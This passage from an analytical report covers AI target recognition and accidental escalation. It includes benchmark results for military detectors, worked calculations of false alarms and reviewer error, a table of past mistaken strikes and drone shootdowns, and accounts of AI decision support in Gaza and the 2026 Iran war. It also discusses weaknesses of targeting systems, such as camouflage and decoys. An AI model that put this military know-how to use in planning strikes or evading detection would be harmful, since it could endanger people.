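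*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors for a European Defence Fund project. The test set was 3,316 video frames of people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as tanks and howitzers, which the project filmed in Norwegian snow and in milder, sometimes rainy weather in France. The detectors had been trained on civilian pictures and only had to choose between "person" and "vehicle". The best scored just under 30. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10 under a stricter rule for placing the box around each object. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7 to 27.1, but made the detectors worse at ground level.

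Some of those low scores come from the scoring method, since a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a poor match. And no competent army would field a detector that had never been trained on images of tanks. The study measures how badly civilian training carries over to military scenes, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training data are still crucial.

A Dutch test comes closer to a system that an army might use. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. They then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the second score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the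 loss, and left the first about the same. The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups of clearly visible vehicles, and the detector's difficulty was in naming the type. Recognition from a drone several kilometres away would be harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

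*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 general-purpose models that read both pictures and text, using questions about 10,738 satellite images of military sites. The best model averaged 71 per cent. One model named the type of site correctly 88 per cent of the time, but none scored above 64 per cent at counting objects or 50 per cent at marking the position of an object described in the question. The best score for inferring a facility's purpose was 67 per cent, which is worrying where a site may serve nuclear as well as conventional forces. Most questions offered a choice of answers, which analysts do not get. However, the study was finished in May 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

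As in the older figures, the main weakness seems to be that performance drops when the scene differs from the training pictures. This can now be fixed faster and more cheaply, provided somebody knows in advance what the new scene will look like.

### Why a confident machine can be wrong

A detector is calibrated when its confidence matches its record, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 turn out to be correct about 80 per cent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that engineers usually study this on data like the training data, and that the match often breaks on anything else. To measure the mismatch, they sort predictions into bands by confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

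calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |share correct − average confidence|

By Simpson's round figures, the Air Force program had a calibration error of at least 0.65, the gap between its 25 per cent accuracy and its 90 per cent confidence. A commander looking at a ranked list of targets with their confidence levels could not detect this error from the screen.

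The mismatch arises because a model learns whatever features separated the labels in its training pictures. If every launcher in those pictures stood on sand, the model may use sand to identify launchers, and nothing in its training teaches it to lower its confidence when the background changes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper warns that operators cannot always tell when performance has declined.

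The software cannot reliably detect a change in its own performance. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that a detector's outputs on unlabelled data do not generally determine its true performance, unless engineers assume something about how conditions have changed. Somebody has to check a sample of the outputs against the truth. At home, a force can send a soldier to look at a vehicle the detector has flagged, but on a rival's territory it may never learn whether the detector was right.

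A small sample of checked cases helps. *VERDICT* (2026), a study unrelated to weapons, adjusted a single number using 100 labelled examples from each unfamiliar setting. Calibration error fell in all eight settings but remained between 0.069 and 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar data. The adjustment also left the order of the predictions unchanged. In a target-recognition system, a crane ranked above a launcher would still be ranked above it, with a lower confidence score.

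Two findings are somewhat reassuring. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviewed earlier studies of road scenes and concluded that unfamiliar conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and missing an object does not trigger a strike on it. Strict scoring also accounts for some measured overconfidence. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studied drone infrared images in which a person fills on average 0.09 per cent of the frame. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these images, partly because the usual rule marks a slightly misplaced box as wrong even when it is visibly on a tiny target.

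Pierson finds that US intelligence has little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, and expects organisations to fall back on manual review until there is some.

### Ten hostile objects among ten thousand

When a detector searches for something rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it performs very well. The following example uses only assumed inputs, not measurements of any real system.

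Assume that a force watches 10,000 objects a day, of which 10 are hostile. Assume that its software flags 90 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The software then raises 9 true alarms and 99.9 false ones (1 per cent of 9,990). Only 9 of about 109 alarms are real, or some 8 per cent. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of all objects, *d* the share of hostile objects that the software catches and *f* the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, Bayes' rule gives

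share of alarms that are real = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083.

The software in this example labels 99 per cent of all objects correctly, yet about eleven in twelve of its alarms are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.9 per cent correctly. A single accuracy figure, such as Maven's 60 per cent, is therefore a poor measure of the danger of a mistaken strike.

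Catching all ten hostile objects would add only one true alarm. Lowering the false-flag rate would help far more, but it would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent before half the alarms were real.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many of the objects are hostile. If 500 of the 10,000 were hostile, as they might be near a front line, the same software would be right in 83 per cent of its alarms. Staff who learned to trust it there would be badly misled if they used it to watch a quiet coast in a crisis. The software's confidence scores can mislead in the same way. If it was calibrated on pictures in which one object in ten was hostile, it might give a vehicle a score of 90 per cent. Where one object in a thousand is hostile, the same evidence justifies a score of only about 7.5 per cent.

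### What a second reviewer adds

If people check every alarm and each reviewer wrongly passes 5 per cent of the false ones, a single reviewer would let through about 5 false alarms a day. If a second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the probability that both pass a given false alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. With 99.9 false alarms a day, about 0.25 a day would get past both reviewers, or one every four days.

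Reviewers who look at the same picture and read the same target folder will tend to make the same mistakes. For two reviewers who each pass a false alarm with probability *q*, and whose errors have a correlation of *r*,

chance that both pass it = *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers accept a false alarm if their errors are independent, and the second is the added chance from the overlap between their errors. With *q* at 0.05 and *r* at an assumed 0.5, the total chance is 0.0025 + 0.02375, or 0.02625. About 2.6 false alarms a day then get past both reviewers, roughly ten times as many as with independent errors.

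If each false alarm has a chance *m* of passing review, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes on a given day is 1 − (1 − *m*)^99.9. The last column of the table also assumes that reviewers pass every real target.

| Review (all inputs assumed) | False alarms passed per day | Chance of at least one a day | False share of all approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5.0 | 99% | 36% |
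| Two, independent errors | 0.25 | 22% | 3% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.6 | 93% | 23% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer cuts the number of false alarms that get through by a factor of twenty. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer only roughly halves that number, because they will pass 52.5 per cent of the false alarms that the first reviewer passed. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the two reviewers would let through nearly three times as many false alarms as they would if their errors were independent.

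None of the tests described above measured how strongly real reviewers' errors correlate, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but correlated errors do make a second reviewer less useful. People briefed on preliminary findings have said that outdated intelligence lay behind the American strike on a school at Minab in Iran, according to Air Force Times. If so, a second reader of the same file would have had little reason to object. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. Such a check could be more useful than a second officer even if the map were less accurate than the officer.

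### What the calculation leaves out

The 2.6 a day are false entries on a list of approved targets. A commander must still choose to fire, so the figure is not a forecast of missile launches.

The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent. The same crane may stand in the same yard for a month, and an analyst who has identified it once can mark it as harmless. Errors also come in clusters, with perhaps fifty false alarms on the morning of a snowfall and none for the rest of the week. Clustering does not change the daily average but lowers the chance of at least one error on a given day, so the 22 and 93 per cent figures are probably too high. It also increases the number of errors on the worst days, which could coincide with a crisis.

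This calculation holds the reviewers' 5 per cent constant, though it would probably change with the length of the queue and how much people trust the machine. Reviewers would also reject some real targets. The force could require a higher score for an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. A government that feared a surprise attack might require a lower one. A rival could build decoys to raise the false-flag rate when it chose.

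Finally, objects in the example are either hostile or harmless, but correctly identifying a launcher does not explain why it left its shelter. A strike could be a disastrous mistake even if the software and both reviewers identified the vehicle correctly.

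## Past losses of surveillance craft and past strikes made in error

Most of the theories above depend on how people react. For example, an owner retaliates for a lost drone, or a government responds to a strike its rival did not intend. Both situations have occurred. Few of the cases involved AI, but nearly all involved a machine and officers who had to work out what was happening, often within minutes.

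### Losses that ended in protest

In December 2016 the crew of USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship, were about to recover two underwater gliders in international waters, some 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, when a Chinese naval vessel lowered a boat and took one of them. According to the Pentagon's account, relayed in Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, everything happened within 500 yards, the Americans demanded the glider back by radio, and the Chinese ship announced that it was returning to normal operations and sailed away. China's defence ministry said instead that the Chinese crew had found an "unidentified device" and removed it to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016).

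Nothing public suggests that Washington considered force. The glider weighed about 60 kilograms and used commercial technology. It had just finished a pre-programmed survey route, according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). The United States protested and within two days had "secured an understanding" through direct talks (quoted in DW, *China to return drone to United States*). An American destroyer collected the glider near where it had been taken, less than a week after the seizure. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman credited the two armed forces' communication channels with preventing a miscalculation (Blanchard, *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*, Reuters, 2016). She also blamed the incident on American surveillance near China.

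China called the glider a hazard to navigation, while the United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel", with the legal protection of a warship, and the two governments never resolved the disagreement. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, published by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, treats the dispute as a sign that states have no settled thresholds for escalation involving uncrewed craft, so either side could cross one without knowing it.

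Iran's shooting down of a US Navy Global Hawk, a large, unarmed, high-altitude surveillance drone, in June 2019 came much closer to causing a strike. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, insisted that the aircraft had been in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz (*U.S. Central Command Statement*, 2019). An American general put it 34 kilometres from the nearest point of the Iranian coast, according to *Navy Drone Shot Down 21 Miles from Iranian Coast, General Says* (2019). That would be about 12 kilometres outside Iran's territorial waters. Iran claimed that it had issued several warnings and that the drone had entered its territory, PBS (2019) reported.

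The next day Trump (2019) wrote that US forces had been "cocked & loaded" to hit three sites, that a general had told him 150 people would die, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Associated Press (2019) questioned why a president would hear the casualty estimate so late, when planners would normally supply it much earlier. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Trump halted attack on Iran saying it was ‘not proportionate’*, Trump later told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. But John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote in a memoir that Trump had approved the strike and changed his mind after a White House lawyer brought him the casualty estimate.

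In every version, an estimate of deaths mattered. It weighed heavily because Iran had killed nobody, and the comparison would have been different if an American crew had died. The United States imposed more sanctions instead of striking, and American newspapers reported a cyberattack on Iranian military computers. The episode also suggests a modest use for decision-support software, which could have shown the estimate beside each option from the start. The president might then not have needed to learn it at the last moment, though he would have depended on the software's estimate being sound.

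An Iranian general said afterwards that a crewed American patrol aircraft had been flying near the Global Hawk and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If so, the absence of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot, and also made the loss easier to forgive. In *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War*, Karlik, a US Navy officer, predicted this pattern more generally. The paper argued that commanders would be tempted to target uncrewed craft because they expect milder consequences, and that a weak response to one seizure might invite another.

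In March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The MQ-9 can carry missiles, but this one was on a surveillance flight. According to US European Command, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one of them struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control while manoeuvring near a zone Moscow had closed for its war in Ukraine. Two days after the incident, the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera. It showed a fighter closing in, a break in the picture and then a bent propeller blade.

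There is no public sign that Washington considered a military response. The US and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, for the first time in months, and so did their top generals. The United States kept flying, although CNN reported that it moved its routes further south. American leaders had tried for a year to stay out of direct combat with Russia and were not going to abandon that policy over the loss of a drone. Russia decorated the pilots, so Moscow presumably did not regard the episode as an embarrassing accident.

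A crewed aircraft had been in more danger over the same sea six months earlier, when a Russian fighter released two missiles near a British Rivet Joint, a surveillance plane that can carry about 30 people. Neither missile hit. Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that Russia had blamed a technical malfunction. Britain accepted this explanation in public, which would have been far harder if the first missile had worked. The BBC later reported, citing Western sources who knew of intercepted communications, that the pilot had taken an ambiguous message from a ground controller for permission to fire, while the pilot of a second fighter had not. The first pilot's reported mistake closely resembles the earlier example of a major who mistakes a recommendation for an order. Britain resumed the flights with fighter escorts.

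In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland overnight. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia launches alongside attack drones to wear down Ukrainian air defences, so few were strictly surveillance craft. Polish and allied fighters shot down several, and a missile that a Polish fighter fired at a drone seems to have caused the worst damage to a house. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus suggested that electronic jamming had sent drones off course. Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected the idea of a mistake, and Russia's real intention remains unknown. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which commits the allies only to talk, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. The drones had killed nobody, and Polish commanders had hours to see that no larger attack was coming.

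### A loss that brought air strikes

The United States did strike in May 2026, after Iran shot down an MQ-1 drone, an older relative of the MQ-9 that can also carry weapons. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and a ceasefire had been in place since April. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) placed the drone over international waters. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had intercepted the drone in Iranian territorial waters, according to The New Region. The two countries had the same dispute over location in 2019.

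This time American fighters attacked air defences, a drone control station and two attack drones on Qeshm Island and around Goruk. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) had traced the missile that destroyed the Global Hawk to the Goruk area. Iran then fired two ballistic missiles towards bases in Kuwait that house American troops. US forces shot them down, and negotiations continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and Kuwait is hit by drone* (2026). On 2 June Iran launched missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain, and the United States struck Qeshm again, as CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026) records.

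CENTCOM described its first strikes as a response to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown, and the attack drones were threatening ships, so the loss of the MQ-1 was not the only reason. Still, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft helped to start an exchange in which missiles flew towards barracks. Unlike in 2019, the two countries had already been bombing each other for months. Aircraft were in position, leaders had already accepted the political consequences of striking Iran, and another raid crossed no new threshold.

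The war also makes it hard to generalise from the loss of one drone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, of which 49 were uncrewed, including at least 45 MQ-9s. When strikes are already happening for other reasons, an outsider can seldom tell whether a particular loss provoked one.

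### A correct display, misread

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American inquiry, had the ship's data tapes. They showed that the Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft and guided the ship's missiles, had correctly followed the airliner as it climbed steadily in its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had reported a military code, probably because a console was still reading signals from the airfield, where a military aircraft stood on the ground. Others called out that the aircraft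 was descending and gathering speed. The large screens did not display altitude, so the crew had to look it up separately and compare one reading with the next. Fogarty suspected that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major part, as people fitted new information to the attack they expected.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He told the regional task force commander that he planned to fire, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The ship sent warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner would not have been monitoring. Because both officers had the authority to approve the shot, this was a mistakenly authorised strike. The commander's approval added little protection because he knew only what the ship had reported.

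Many Iranian leaders thought the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately. Iran nevertheless took its complaint to the UN Security Council and later to the International Court of Justice, and the United States agreed in 1996 to compensate the families. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire two weeks after the shootdown. Some historians believe the loss of the airliner helped persuade Tehran that it could not go on fighting if the United States was joining the war. If they are right, fear of escalation helped contain the incident, which gives little reason to expect the same restraint from a stronger country.

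### Wrong coordinates and no hurry

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. Haste cannot explain the error. The CIA had proposed a strike on a Yugoslav arms-procurement office, but the coordinates given to the bomber were those of the embassy, some 300 metres from the office.

George Tenet, then the CIA director, explained the error to Congress that July. An officer had the target's correct street address but no map that marked the building, and estimated its position from house numbers on a parallel street. Tenet called this method wholly unsuitable for aiming bombs. Reviewers then checked the location against databases of places that aircraft must not hit. Those databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so the check found no conflict. One intelligence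 officer suspected the building was the wrong one and telephoned colleagues in Europe, but nobody stopped the raid.

The people who approved the target believed the file, so this too was a mistakenly authorised strike. They had days to catch the mistake, but several reviews missed it because they all relied on the same stale information, as may also have happened at Minab. More time helps only if somebody uses it to consult a different source, such as a recent diplomatic list or a person who has visited the street.

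China, a nuclear power, did not believe the explanation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control. The two presidents had a new hotline, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. The dispute presumably stayed political because China had no part in the war, its forces and territory were untouched, and it wanted to join the World Trade Organization. Clinton apologised publicly, and the United States paid compensation for the victims and the building.

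### A machine that saw missiles

In the two weeks after the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both of its crew died.

British investigators reported that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was cut off from the wider air picture because it had not yet received all its communications equipment. Its crew believed a missile was diving at them and had about a minute to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so the strike counts as mistakenly authorised. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise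 false alarms.

The second loss, a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot died, is harder to classify. The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an officer ordering the launchers to "ready", meaning that they should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready let it fire. On that account, nobody ordered a shot at this target. Officers had authorised automatic fire in advance, but the officer who gave the last order did not realise it would let the battery fire.

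The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Counting the two lost aircraft, 2 of 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit a friendly target, but only about one aircraft was lost per 20,000 sorties. The loss rate per encounter was higher, because not every sortie passed a Patriot battery, but the pattern still resembles the earlier example of ten hostile objects among ten thousand.

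Both losses were contained because they happened within an alliance. Britain and the United States investigated and had no reason to suspect an attack. The errors still affected how other people behaved. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot whose warning equipment indicated a hostile radar fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt.

### Launches that nobody with authority ordered

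Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence crews then waited for an American reply. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran a few hours later, and a Revolutionary Guard battery hit it with two missiles, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and not realigned it properly, so its bearings were off by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore looked like an object approaching the city. The operator tried to report it, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval. A Guard commander said that the crew had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.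 According to the investigators' timeline, they had somewhat longer, but still less than a minute.

If that account is correct, the strike was mistaken and unauthorised. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a plan to shoot down an airliner, but blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open while air defence batteries were on alert. Iran denied responsibility for three days. By then the wider crisis was easing, because the missile attack on the bases had killed no Americans and Washington had decided not to respond with force. Most of the dead were Iranian citizens or residents of Canada, and the governments that sought justice for them did so through negotiation and the courts. Shooting down an American aircraft by mistake would have been much more dangerous.

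India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022 is the nearest precedent for an unauthorised conventional strike between nuclear-armed states. The missile, which carried no explosive warhead, flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and fell near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. The flight lasted under seven minutes, about half of it in Pakistani airspace.

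India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. A court of inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. In a later court case, the air force stated that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box, which made the launch possible. Nobody in India had picked a target, so the launch did not result from mistaken identification, and better recognition software would not have prevented it.

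Pakistani radar operators saw a fast object turn towards their country. They could track its path but could not tell what it carried or why it had been launched. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared a similar missile to strike back but did not fire it because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armed forces, and India did not publicly admit the launch until two days later. Pakistan had several reasons to wait, because the launch came in peacetime and involved a single missile that did not explode, but it would have had fewer during an exchange of fire.

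### Air-defence errors in the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran has produced more such errors, some still under investigation. On 2 March, the war's third day, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, but all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. A former American pilot told the magazine that the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's identification transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, to look at the aircraft. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, what the Kuwaiti displays showed or who approved the shots.

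The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. A day earlier an Iranian drone had evaded the defences of Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, a US Army investigation confirmed (Arab Times, *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses*, 2026). Iranian aircraft were also a threat, and Qatar shot down two Su-24 bombers that week, according to TWZ (2026). The Vincennes case similarly followed a missed attack. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to stop an Iraqi attack that killed 37 of them, and later captains knew this. A missed attack may make forces more likely to fire at the next false alarm, although two cases cannot prove that.

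A week later an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. CENTCOM said that an Iranian drone had hit the area and called reports of a failed Patriot interceptor a "LIE" (IBTimes UK, *Bahrain Missile Strike Report Challenges Iran Blame, Suggests US-Operated Patriot Missile*). On 21 March Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said the missile had been intercepting an Iranian drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, Reuters, 2026).

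Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, reconstructed the interceptor's flight from a video, the positions of buildings and photographs of the damage. They traced it to a battery they judged to be American. The interceptor followed a much lower path than the one fired before it, and a flash appeared 1.3 seconds after it passed out of sight, when it was probably above the damaged streets. There was no crater and no drone debris. They have moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion, and they believe that the interceptor's own explosion did most of the damage. They think a misfire is the most likely cause, but they also consider a false radar return, in which case the battery would have fired at nothing. The public evidence is not good enough to determine whether this was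 an authorised shot that failed or one authorised by mistake.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, CENTCOM issued a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The Pentagon had at first considered an Iranian missile a likely cause. An Iranian news agency initially credited Iran's air defences with shooting the jet down, but later withdrew the report (Pavithran, 2026, *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*).

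For a short time, American officials suspected Iran of something it had not done, while an Iranian outlet boasted of it. A retaliatory strike in those two days would have been authorised by mistake, based on a false account of who had fired. The pilot's survival must have made it easier to wait. Established forces and experienced crews also make such misidentifications. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American fighter that was returning to its carrier.

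### The cases side by side

| Incident | Kind of act | Time to decide on firing | Deaths | Response of the injured side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US glider, 2016 | Deliberate seizure | – | 0 | Protested and recovered it |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Deliberate shootdown | Not public | 0 | Prepared a strike, then cancelled it |
| MQ-9, 2023 | Collision during an aggressive intercept | – | 0 | Protested and telephoned Moscow |
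| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Intention disputed | – | 0 | Shot some down and consulted NATO |
| MQ-1, 2026 | Deliberate shootdown | Not public | 0 | Bombed radar and control sites |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Mistakenly authorised | Under 4 minutes | 290 | Went to the UN and the courts |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Mistakenly authorised | Days | 3 | Suspended military contacts |
| Tornado, 2003 | Mistakenly authorised | About 1 minute | 2 | Held an inquiry |
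| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic fire without a specific order | Not public | 1 | Held an inquiry |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Unauthorised | Under 1 minute | 176 | Sought redress in talks and courts |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Unauthorised | None | 0 | Demanded a joint inquiry |
| F-15Es and F-16, 2026 | Mistaken; authority not public | Not public | 0 | Began inquiries |

The number of deaths poorly predicts the response. Nearly all of the dead were on the two airliners, and neither loss led to a retaliatory strike. Only one drone loss led to bombing, though nobody was aboard. It seems to have mattered more whether the two sides were already fighting and whether the injured side could hit back. Iran could not have won a war with the United States in 1988, and Ukraine and Canada were unlikely to bomb Tehran. Allies did not want to retaliate. That leaves few cases in which a strong state had a grievance against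 a rival and a real choice about whether to retaliate.

Fewer still involved two nuclear powers. In Belgrade an American weapon hit the Chinese embassy, and at Mian Channu an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, but neither hit damaged any military force. In no incident in the table did a mistaken strike destroy a missile launcher, warning radar or command post that the victim needed for its nuclear deterrent. The table also suffers from selection bias. Analysts remember these events as separate incidents because they ended, whereas a mistaken shot that helped to start a war might survive only as a disputed detail in the history of that war. The table also omits near misses that have been kept secret.

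Governments took days to disclose what had happened, which is worrying for a faster crisis. India took two days to admit its launch, Iran took three to admit shooting down Flight 752, and Bahrain took twelve to acknowledge the Patriot. They could wait because nobody feared that a second missile would arrive before the explanation.

Nobody has documented a modern image-recognition model or a DSS recommendation as the cause of any strike in the table. Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, and the Belgrade error came from paper maps and old databases. The cases are good evidence of how people treat a machine's output under pressure, but they cannot show how often a learned model will be wrong or what happens when central decision support spreads one mistaken label.

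## AI decision support in recent wars

Israel used AI decision-support software to draw up target lists in Gaza from 2023, and the United States relied heavily on the Maven Smart System when it attacked Iran in 2026. On the first morning of the Iran war, an American strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A US database still listed the school as a naval building. Journalists and a UN mission have worked out much of what went wrong, but the Pentagon has kept its own inquiry private.

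### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The Israeli armed forces have used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and another, Lavender, to score people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day.

Most public knowledge of the Israeli army's Lavender system comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for a 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although a check of several hundred names had found roughly one in ten to be wrong. The Israeli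 army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

If the officers are right, the army knew roughly how often the list was wrong and accepted the errors, so the resulting deaths followed from policy more than from accident. Hamas also had no nuclear forces that a mistaken strike could have threatened. The main lesson from Gaza for accidental escalation is that review can become a formality when a list grows much faster than the staff who check it.

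### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven takes in imagery, radar data and reports from human sources, and that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets. Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, scans documents for the system and summarises the relevant ones. One wrong entry in a shared record can therefore affect the map, the summary and the strike plan.

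Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes a model that mostly reads and summarises documents. *Incident 1492*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI-linked harms, describes Maven as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated in the Minab strike. The difference may not matter much in the case of the school, because a model that summarises a file and a model that picks targets from it will both repeat the file's mistakes unless something else contradicts them.

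The American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One of them was Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose killing had a deliberate strategic effect. After a month the total had reached 13,000. These totals exclude suggested targets that were not struck, and the Pentagon has not published how many suggestions people rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers screened the suggestions or simply approved them all.

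People approved the strikes. Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, which the United States has compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would also look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Commanders then decide whether to strike. The public does not know which officers approved the first day's targets or how long they spent on each.

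In the army exercises that CSIS described, about 20 people with Maven matched the output of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. By a rough calculation, 20 people who each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets would have about 14 minutes of labour per target, including paperwork, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours. The real staff was surely larger than 20, and they could have examined many fixed targets long before the war. But the labour that the software saves includes time in which somebody might have noticed a schoolyard.

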